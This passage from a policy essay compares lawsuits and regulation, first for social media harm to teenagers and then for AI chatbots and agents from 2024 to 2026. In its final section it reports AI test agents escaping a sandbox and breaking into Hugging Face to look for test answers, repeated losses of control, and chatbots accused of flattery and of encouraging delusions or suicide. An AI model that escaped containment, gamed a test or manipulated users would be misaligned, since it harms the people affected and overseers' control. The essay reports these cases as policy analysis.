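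| First attorney-general settlement | No major role | 1997 | 2004 |
| First binding rule | Britain 1931; United States early 1970s | Warning labels from 1966, set by Congress; FDA powers from 2009 | In force before sales began |
| Fall in use or harm (United States) | Use from 1974; mesothelioma death rate from the 1990s | Use from 1964 | Prescriptions from 2010; large fall in deaths in 2024 |

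## Social media, 2022 to 2026: lawsuits, attorneys general and lawmakers

The litigation over social media and teenagers followed the same order as the tobacco litigation. Injured people sued first, and attorneys general won the big settlement. But the first winning verdict took about four years, compared with forty-two for tobacco. The social media cases also allow a better comparison with regulation, because Britain, the European Union and Australia were making rules for the same apps during the American cases.

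A fair starting date is September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had copied. Some described company research that found Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. This was weaker evidence than doctors had against asbestos or cigarettes. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers' mental health, and the companies maintain that no science shows it causes mental illness.

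### Private suits and the Los Angeles verdict

In January 2022 a Connecticut mother sued Meta (Facebook and Instagram) and Snap (Snapchat) over the suicide of her eleven-year-old daughter. Other families followed, and in October 2022 the federal cases went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California, for joint pretrial work. The district court's *Order Largely Denying in Part Meta's Motion to Dismiss* describes how the group grew to hundreds of actions by young people, school districts, local governments and states against Meta, Snap, TikTok and Google's YouTube. Another large group went to Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles state court, and one of those cases was the first to reach a jury.

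The main legal obstacle was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs got around it by suing over the design of the apps rather than the posts. They argued that endless scrolling, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters made the apps a "digital casino", and that the companies had built those features themselves.

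The first plaintiff to test this theory at trial was Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. TikTok and Snap settled with her beforehand. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes the evidence. Jurors saw a Meta document about winning teenagers by bringing them in as "tweens", and another showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. The companies cited records of abuse at home and pointed out that Kaley's therapist had never noted social media as a factor. The jury only had to find that her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not that the apps had created them.

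On 25 March 2026 the jury found for Kaley. It held that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and had failed to warn users of the dangers, according to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*. Her lawyers, The Lanier Law Firm, report in *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict* that the jury also found malice, oppression and fraud. Such a finding allows punitive damages in California. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70 per cent, or $4.2 million, and Google's was $1.8 million. Kuhl refused a new trial on 9 June and again rejected the Section 230 defence, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Meta then appealed, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict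 that found it to blame* (2026).

Meta took in about $200 billion in 2025, so $4.2 million is about eleven minutes of its revenue. The verdict mattered because it was a bellwether for about 2,000 similar suits pending at the time. If each were worth $6 million, the total would be $12 billion. That estimate is very crude, because school districts claim different losses from individuals and many plaintiffs would lose, but it shows why the companies took one young woman's case so seriously.

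The companies settled rather than risk a second verdict that autumn. Kuhl's next trial was to combine the claims of two teenagers, Kadence from Mississippi and Shawna from Illinois. TikTok and YouTube settled weeks before it, Meta a few days before, and Snap on 2 November, the week opening statements were due. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) notes that the terms are confidential. The plaintiffs presumably got money, but nobody outside the negotiations can check whether any company also promised to change its app.

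### The states' cases

The attorneys general began investigating before the first family sued, but they took longer to go to court. A group of them announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021, two months after the first Haugen stories. On 24 October 2023, 33 states sued Meta in federal court. They alleged that Meta had designed features that drove compulsive use, lied to the public about safety, and collected data from children under 13 in breach of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a 1998 federal law. Gonzalez Rogers let most of the claims proceed. In 2026, after a hearing in April, the U.S. District Court in Oakland refused to decide the case for Meta without a trial.

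New Mexico sued separately in December 2023, mainly over child predators on Facebook and Instagram. On 24 March 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury there ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety. Reason (2026), which opposed the case, noted that the state had asked for $2 billion. A judge without a jury then considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. On 6 August the judge ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce the harm to young people.

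The federal trial opened on 18 August with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as plaintiffs. Another 25 states were waiting for later trials, according to Middle Tennessee State University. Tennessee's own trial against Meta was also under way. These cases ended on 26 August, when Meta settled with 51 attorneys general, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Texas received a separate $1 billion, New Mexico kept its judgment, and Florida continued its lawsuit.

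The settlement guarantees the states $12 billion over ten years and could pay them up to $17.1 billion in total. The rest of the money and some of the restrictions depend on whether Meta's rivals accept similar obligations. The terms below come from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

| | What Meta must do now | If its rivals join |
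|---|---|---|
| Payment to the states | $12 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |
| Daily limit for users under 18 | Two hours | One hour |
| Night-time block for users under 18 | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

The limit and the block apply by default, and only a parent can lift them. Meta must also silence notifications to teenagers at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer teenagers a feed that is not personalised by an algorithm. It must answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

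The agreement is a consent judgment, so the states can return to the judge without starting a new case if Meta breaks these promises. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal for 29 states on the day they filed it, after questioning the lawyers about the details, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports. An independent auditor will check compliance for five years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor can examine Meta's raw data and internal documents and report directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are not otherwise binding.

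The provisions on rivals guard against what happened after the tobacco settlement, when firms outside it gained market share. TikTok, YouTube and Snap can satisfy the condition by settling on similar terms, by becoming subject to a law that imposes them, or by complying voluntarily in a way that someone can verify. In Meta's account, reported by Fortune (2026), the condition concerns only TikTok and YouTube, each of which would also have to pay a matching share. The condition can lapse if a new, similar app attracts at least five million teenagers for half an hour a day over four months.

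TikTok settled with Alabama about a month later. The company will pay $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found that some of the wording was identical to that of Meta's settlement but that the promises about the product were considerably weaker. Alabama also signed the Meta deal, which requires a state that gives a competitor better terms for comparable claims to offer Meta the same terms. If that clause covers the TikTok agreement, Alabama may have loosened the rules for both companies.

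Private plaintiffs won the first verdict over the design of these apps and some undisclosed payments, while attorneys general won every publicly visible change to the apps. The two efforts helped each other. The families' cases tested the argument about design, and the March verdicts showed Meta what juries might do. Meta had warned that the litigation could leave it liable for as much as $1.4 trillion. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited both the evidence coming out at trial and a bill pending in California, so legislators may deserve some credit too.

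Before the settlement, in September 2024, Meta had begun moving teenagers on Instagram into accounts that were private by default, muted notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and reminded users to leave the app after an hour. By then it faced private suits, state suits, new European rules and a bill in Congress, and there is no good way to tell which of them persuaded it. The settlement's main additions are that teenagers can no longer dismiss the time limit on their own and that Meta can't quietly withdraw the protections.

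The settlement leaves the private cases and the school districts' cases pending. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta was trying "to stop the bleeding" from those suits and would fail.

### What lawmakers and agencies did in the same years

Congress did very little. In February 2022, a month after the Connecticut suit, senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from harmful design. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it, and it expired at the end of that Congress. In 2025, the next Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, and several members introduced wider bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation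 of Social Media* (2026). Tech Oversight's *44 AGs Oppose the House's Industry-Written KIDS Act* reports that 44 attorneys general opposed one of the House's proposals, the KIDS Act.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and children's privacy law, had narrower powers and used them slowly. In May 2023 it proposed to bar Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta challenged the agency's authority in court, and two years later the proposal was still unresolved. The FTC also updated its rules on the data of children under 13, but the review lasted from 2019 to January 2025, and most companies had until April 2026 to comply. State legislatures moved faster, but federal judges blocked several of their laws, including age-verification requirements in Arkansas and Utah.

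Regulators abroad acted much earlier. The British data-protection regulator's code for services likely to be used by children took full effect on 2 September 2021, less than two weeks before the first Haugen story. In the two months before that deadline, Instagram made new accounts for under-16s private by default, YouTube turned off autoplay for teenagers, and TikTok stopped sending them notifications late in the evening. The timing suggests that the code influenced the companies, though not all of them credited it and they made many of the changes worldwide.

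Britain's broader Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, two days after the American states sued Meta. The communications regulator, Ofcom, then spent almost two years writing the detailed codes, and the duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. The British duties applied to the whole industry thirteen months before the American settlement took effect for one company. However, they came into force more than six years after the government's first full proposal in April 2019.

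The EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in late August 2023. They had to assess and reduce risks to minors, stop showing minors advertisements based on profiling, and offer every user a feed not based on profiling. Meta promised American teenagers such a feed three years later. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

The Act also produced one very quick result. In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that paid users in points for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the feature, and TikTok withdrew it within days. On 5 August the company's promise never to bring it back in the EU became legally binding. The case took 105 days, whereas the American states took two years and ten months from their complaint against Meta to a settlement. The Commission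 was much slower with features that were already popular. It opened a broader investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and didn't reach a preliminary finding that endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications broke the law until February 2026.

Australia chose the bluntest rule, a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. Parliament passed it in November 2024, eight days after the government introduced the bill, and allowed about a day for public submissions. The ban took effect on 10 December 2025, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million, and by mid-January 2026 platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure doesn't show how many children opened new accounts with false ages, or whether those who stayed away were better off.

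| Who acted | When it first bound companies | Main effect on how apps treat minors |
|---|---|---|
| British data-protection regulator | September 2021 | Privacy and design standards |
| European Union | August 2023 | Risk reduction, no profiled advertising to minors, a non-profiled feed |
| Ofcom, under the Online Safety Act | July 2025 | Duties to protect children from harmful content |
| Australian parliament | December 2025 | No accounts for under-16s |
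| American attorneys general | August 2026 | Time limits, night block and audits, for Meta |
| American private plaintiffs | No public order to change a product | Damages and confidential settlements |

Private lawsuits began before any body in the table acted, except the British data-protection regulator, but they come last when ranked by first binding obligation. The strongest point in litigation's favour is that US courts bound Meta before Congress acted on the design of its apps, but public officials brought those cases.

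### Were the settlements a good way to make rules?

Some critics think the states settled for too little. Florida's attorney general called the money "peanuts", and $12 billion over ten years is $1.2 billion a year, about 0.6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the terms were weaker than those his state had won in court. He is right about the money, since New Mexico's two awards total $942 million, about four times the average guaranteed share of the 51 attorneys general, though it is one of the less populous states. But Meta said it would appeal the jury's award, while the settling states gave up the chance of more in return for certainty. Calvert (2026) notes in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that neither side in a settlement gets everything it sought.

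The product terms have gaps as well. Jennifer King, a privacy scholar at Stanford, noted that the deal does not restrict endless scrolling, although that feature was central to the case against the apps. Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law objected that it relies too heavily on parents. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified for the states, wanted obligations tied to results, with someone other than Meta measuring the harm. The lack of such obligations seems to me the most important gap, because Meta can comply with every time limit while the level of harm stays the same. The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents may never learn whether that has happened.

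Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, raises a different objection. He argues that the states used a lawsuit to obtain some terms that they could not have legislated, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. The clearest example is the ban on showing teenagers like counts. In 2025 a federal appeals court blocked a similar provision in a California law because the state had less restrictive ways to protect children. Kosseff also objects to rules about "risky stunts" and other lawful content, and to age checks that make it harder for adults to remain anonymous.

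The settlement states that all parties signed it freely. Kosseff doubts that a company facing a possible $1.4 trillion loss could choose freely, and adds that Meta cannot give up the rights of its users, who took no part in the deal. The argument is strong against the terms on likes and content, but weaker against the whole deal, because the same appeals court refused to block the California law's restrictions on personalised feeds for minors. Legislatures can probably impose some of these terms directly, so a court might have to assess the settlement term by term.

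Keller accepts much of the constitutional criticism but is more troubled by the payments. Keller writes that Meta is offering state officials "a bounty" to impose particular rules on its competitors, and found no precedent for this. Alabama stands to more than double its money if other states settle with TikTok. The danger is that an attorney general will press a rival to accept Meta's terms to trigger a payment, even when different terms would suit the rival's product better. Legislation can also trigger the payments, so the states now have a financial interest in what their own lawmakers enact. Internet users had no chance to comment on the arrangement.

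The aim is defensible, even if the method is not, because a teenager locked out of Instagram at midnight can open TikTok. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the problem "industry-wide" in OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026), and Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee turned critic, thought the deal could become close to a national standard. Swift (2026) found that TikTok, YouTube and Snap were still silent two days after the announcement. TikTok's later deal with Alabama suggests that a company can copy the payment scheme while offering less protection.

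More broadly, supporters answer that Congress had left the states no better choice. Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls* (2026) describes plaintiffs and attorneys general turning to litigation because there was no comprehensive federal law. Zweifel-Keegan, of a professional association for privacy specialists, saw the settlement as a faster way to get a framework that lawmakers had long wanted but could not require. This is a fair account of the American position in 2026, but it does not show that lawsuits are inherently faster than legislation, since three other jurisdictions had legislated by then. It also does not remove the constitutional problem, which is part of the reason American legislation stalled.

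The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, argues that legislation could have a more lasting effect and that the settlement should be judged by whether young people are measurably safer. It is too early to know whether they are. Meta has a year to build a system that reliably tells children, teenagers and adults apart, and until it works, a 15-year-old who claims to be 20 can avoid all the limits.

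## AI since 2024: what lawsuits and regulators have each done

Some of the lawyers who sued social media companies also filed the first lawsuits over AI chatbots, again arguing that the product was defectively designed. Chatbots injure particular people, who can sue or whose families can sue for them. AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little human direction, have caused a different kind of harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which put many people at risk but injured few. The two kinds of harm need separate timelines because a private lawsuit normally requires an injured plaintiff, while an attorney-general suit doesn't.

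### The first suits over chatbot deaths

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had been talking for months to a character on Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented personalities. On 22 October 2024, 237 days after his death, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In a petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), her lawyers call it the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company.

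Garcia sued eight months after the injury, which is very quick by the standards of asbestos or cigarette litigation. Sewell was harmed within a year of first using the app, whereas asbestos takes decades to cause disease. The app had also stored the conversations, so Garcia had important evidence before discovery began.

Character.AI announced new protections for minors around the time she sued, including a message that points users who mention self-harm to a crisis line. The company had already introduced some of them, so the suit may have influenced the date of the announcement more than its contents.

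On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of Garcia's claims proceed. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes two parts of the ruling that matter for later cases. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech that users have a right to receive. Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. She also treated the app as a product because Garcia objected to specific design features, and this let the strict-liability claim proceed. Earlier rulings mostly had not treated software as a product.

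The ruling doesn't bind other judges. In July 2025 Conway refused Character Technologies an early appeal, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no higher court ruled on either point. OpenAI still describes ChatGPT in its court filings as "a software-based service".

Character.AI made its largest change shortly before the settlement. On 25 November 2025, 399 days after Garcia sued, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This protected far more children than awarding damages to one family could have, but it is hard to say how much her suit contributed. By then the company also faced several other suits, a federal inquiry, a new California law on companion chatbots (SB 243) and a Senate bill to ban such apps for minors. Its announcement mentioned news reports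 and questions from regulators. But Garcia's case had helped to alert those officials, and she testified to the Senate in September 2025. Her suit was probably a necessary part of the pressure, though not enough by itself.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is better evidence for the speed of private litigation. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued 137 days later, on 26 August, for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, but the company never cut off the conversations, although it used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that he misused ChatGPT.

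On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about improvements it hoped to make to its safeguards, such as easier access to emergency services. It introduced parental controls for all families 34 days later, on 29 September. OpenAI said in the post that recent cases of people in crisis had led it to share its plans then, so the suit deserves some credit, at least for the timing.

The Raine lawsuit does not deserve all the credit for OpenAI's controls. Five days before they appeared, Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the Raine case and other harm to children. Bonta had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed his clearance to restructure. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI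 over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he gave it that autumn in return for a binding agreement with several security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. He obtained these commitments without suing, about two months after the Raines filed their case.

OpenAI had also shown that it could act quickly without legal pressure. In April 2025, the month Adam died, it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because users complained that it flattered them too much. A company can change a chatbot for all users overnight, whereas asbestos manufacturers could not change insulation already inside buildings. Delays in fixing a chatbot therefore come more from deciding to act than from making the change.

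### Twelve cases in one court

On 6 November 2025, MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* reported seven more cases brought by the same two groups of lawyers, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative and "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too ready to agree with users.

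On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco ordered these seven cases coordinated with *Raine* and four others under California's version of multidistrict litigation. The order halted all twelve cases until a new judge could take charge and barred discovery motions in the meantime. OpenAI, which had separately asked for a stay, supported coordination. Adam's father and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the cases, opposed it. The Raines had the most to lose from the delay because they had sued more than two months before the other families.

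Eight months later, on 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits that it expected to join the group. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose family says he had no history of mental illness before about three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. The plaintiffs in the other two survived what they describe as psychosis brought on by the chatbot. *Raine* had been filed almost fourteen months earlier, and the announcement gave no trial date.

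Other cases are proceeding separately. Federal judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. He reasoned that the state cases would not resolve all of its claims. A victim of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued OpenAI. The government of British Columbia has sued too, alleging that the company could have prevented a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge by telling the police how the attacker had used ChatGPT. These plaintiffs face the added problem that another person did the killing. In every death case, the families must also prove that the chatbot was a cause.

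OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the main product in dispute, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, ten days after the coordination order. The company had newer models and said that few people still chose GPT-4o, so the litigation may have had little to do with the decision. The cases can still produce compensation and establish what reasonable care requires. But an order to redesign GPT-4o would now help hardly anyone, and to get an order covering later models, the families would have to show that those models share its faults.

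### A court order in four days

A California case from April 2026 shows how fast a judge can act in an emergency. A woman sued OpenAI on Thursday 9 April, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and generated false clinical reports portraying her as dangerous. He had sent the reports to her family, friends and colleagues. On Monday 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until 6 May. He also ordered the company to hand over the man's chat logs, which plaintiffs normally get only in discovery, by 17 April, eight days after she sued.

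Her lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the judge had needed less than one business day. That is true only if the time is counted from the emergency request, since the order came four days after the complaint. *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already suspended the account on 8 April, the day before she sued. The company says it first learned of the situation on 8 April. If it learned from her lawyers, the threat of a suit may have caused the suspension. The order then prevented OpenAI from lifting it.

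The woman alleges that OpenAI's automated system had shut the account in August 2025 over a reference to weapons capable of mass casualties, and that an employee restored it the next day. She also says the company failed to act on her own report of abuse. If she is right, about eight months passed between OpenAI's first warning and a lasting suspension. The order protected her from one user, but it did not require OpenAI to change how ChatGPT responds to other people with similar delusions.

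### Nine states sue over ChatGPT

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, 279 days after the Raines did. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint makes ten claims in more than 80 pages, including negligence, strict liability, deception and public nuisance. The state wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, the company's gains from the alleged wrongdoing, and an order about its future conduct. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) begins by disputing a statement on OpenAI's page about parental controls, which the company introduced after the Raine suit, so Florida evidently does not think they solved the problem.

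On 28 September Uthmeier also asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. The injunction would restrict the company far more than anything the families have won.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, seven weeks after the settlement with Meta. Each state filed in its own courts, but they share lawyers, and their complaints share much of the same text. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) traces many of the claims to the social media cases. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, or helped or failed to discourage people considering violence or suicide. They also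 accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent and of using flattery and simulated emotion to keep people in conversation. The states also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa brings a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

A state that alleges deception can focus on what OpenAI promised and knew, and does not have to prove, as the families do, why a particular person died. If the state wins or settles, the result could also cover every user there. But all nine cases were still pending in mid-October 2026, and no change to ChatGPT can yet be traced to a judgment or settlement in any of them; OpenAI had introduced the parental controls eight months before Florida sued.

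### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its AI had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, apparently looking for answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets but found no effect on customers' other models, datasets or applications.

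OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the disclosure. The company said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Nobody had yet sued over the break-in. Fear of a lawsuit may have contributed to these changes, but OpenAI had good reason to improve security anyway, because the agents had also compromised part of its own research infrastructure.

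Public officials began asking questions soon afterwards. By 6 September Bonta had opened an investigation, and he said his office had been involved since the start. A group of 15 states also demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 30 September Bonta served the company with a subpoena as part of a formal investigation (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). News emerged the same day that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and other AI developers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* treats both as signs that official inquiries were intensifying.

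A private plaintiff sued over the break-in before any of these officials did. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, 70 days after the disclosure. It asked for an injunction but no damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that he hoped an order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models (*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

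LASST's case shows how awkwardly private litigation fits a cyberattack on someone other than the plaintiff. The obvious plaintiff, Hugging Face, had not sued, which Whitmer attributed to "structural reasons", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A company may well hesitate to sue a much larger one in its own industry. California's Unfair Competition Law required LASST to show an injury of its own, and it says that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. California's supreme court accepted a similar theory in 2023, when a doctors' association sued an insurer, so the argument has some chance of succeeding.

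The second difficulty is proving knowledge, because LASST relies on a state computer-crime law that covers anyone who "knowingly" gains access to a system without permission. Since January 2026, another California law has prevented a developer from defending itself by saying that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but a plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. LASST answers that OpenAI's employees either knew or were wilfully blind, pointing to the company's decision to run the tests without its usual cyber safeguards. A court may find that decision careless without finding that anyone knowingly broke into Hugging Face.

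Iowa sued on 14 October, 85 days after the disclosure, but its suit was mainly about ChatGPT, and only one count dealt with the testing of agents. On 16 November 2026, 118 days after the disclosure and 48 days after LASST sued, California Attorney General Bonta filed a suit centred on the break-in. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it monitored them. During his investigation, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times.

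Bonta claims that OpenAI's conduct was an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and that its testing is a public nuisance because it threatens everyone who relies on a computer or the internet. He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from them. He also wants each of the two defendants to pay $2,500 per violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed reports and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

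The nuisance claim lets California sue over a danger to the public without waiting for a serious injury. By contrast, Weil's proposal to award punitive damages after near misses would depend on a victim like Hugging Face coming forward. Public nuisance worked for New Mexico against Meta, but Oklahoma lost its opioid judgment on appeal because the state's supreme court thought the trial judge had extended the doctrine too far.

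The penalty will depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the 80 losses of control once for each defendant, the total would be about $400,000, which is negligible for OpenAI. If it counted every Californian whom the company misled, the total could reach billions. The requested order matters more for safety because it could govern tests that OpenAI runs before releasing a model.

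### The rules that regulators and lawmakers have made

The FTC opened its chatbot inquiry on 11 September 2025, sixteen days after the Raine suit was filed. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Meta, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and what they tell parents. The inquiry was a study and did not require the companies to change anything, but the FTC could use their answers in a later enforcement case.

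Broader rules for frontier developers have come mainly from the states. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency-services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They also must not retaliate against employees who warn of serious risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

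California's legislature first took up a bill on catastrophic AI risks in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. SB 53 came into force only three months after it was signed, but almost two years after the legislature took up that first bill. That was still more than six months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

SB 53 was in force, but it fitted the Hugging Face incident poorly. It treats loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents at Hugging Face physically hurt nobody. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring, but it excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke it and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This may be why Bonta's complaint leads with two much older laws. Their broad standards cover incidents of a kind that SB 53 mostly leaves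 out, which is the advantage courts have in Posner's framework.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, and the state's attorney general can sue to collect them. New York has already opened registration.

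A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits, the part that most resembles the Meta settlement, start last, in 2028. Congress could preempt all three laws before then.

The European Union started earlier, with the European Commission proposing the AI Act in April 2021. The Act became law on 1 August 2024. Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The Commission enforces these duties and has been able to fine developers since August 2026. National authorities will enforce most of the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

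Those high-risk rules were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed the main group to 2 December 2027 and the rules for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. That ban started 128 days after the amendment entered into force, and the European Commission confirmed in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) that it now applies. In the United States, a federal appeals court paused a Minnesota ban aimed at the same problem while the AI company xAI appealed, as Bot Mutiny notes.

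The White House has relied on promises from developers, who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, the day that LASST sued. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

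The accord is voluntary, so no agency can penalise a company simply for missing the deadline. But if a company publicly claims to have met its commitments when it has not, the FTC or a state could accuse it of deception. California is making a similar argument about OpenAI's earlier safety promises.

### The two records on one clock

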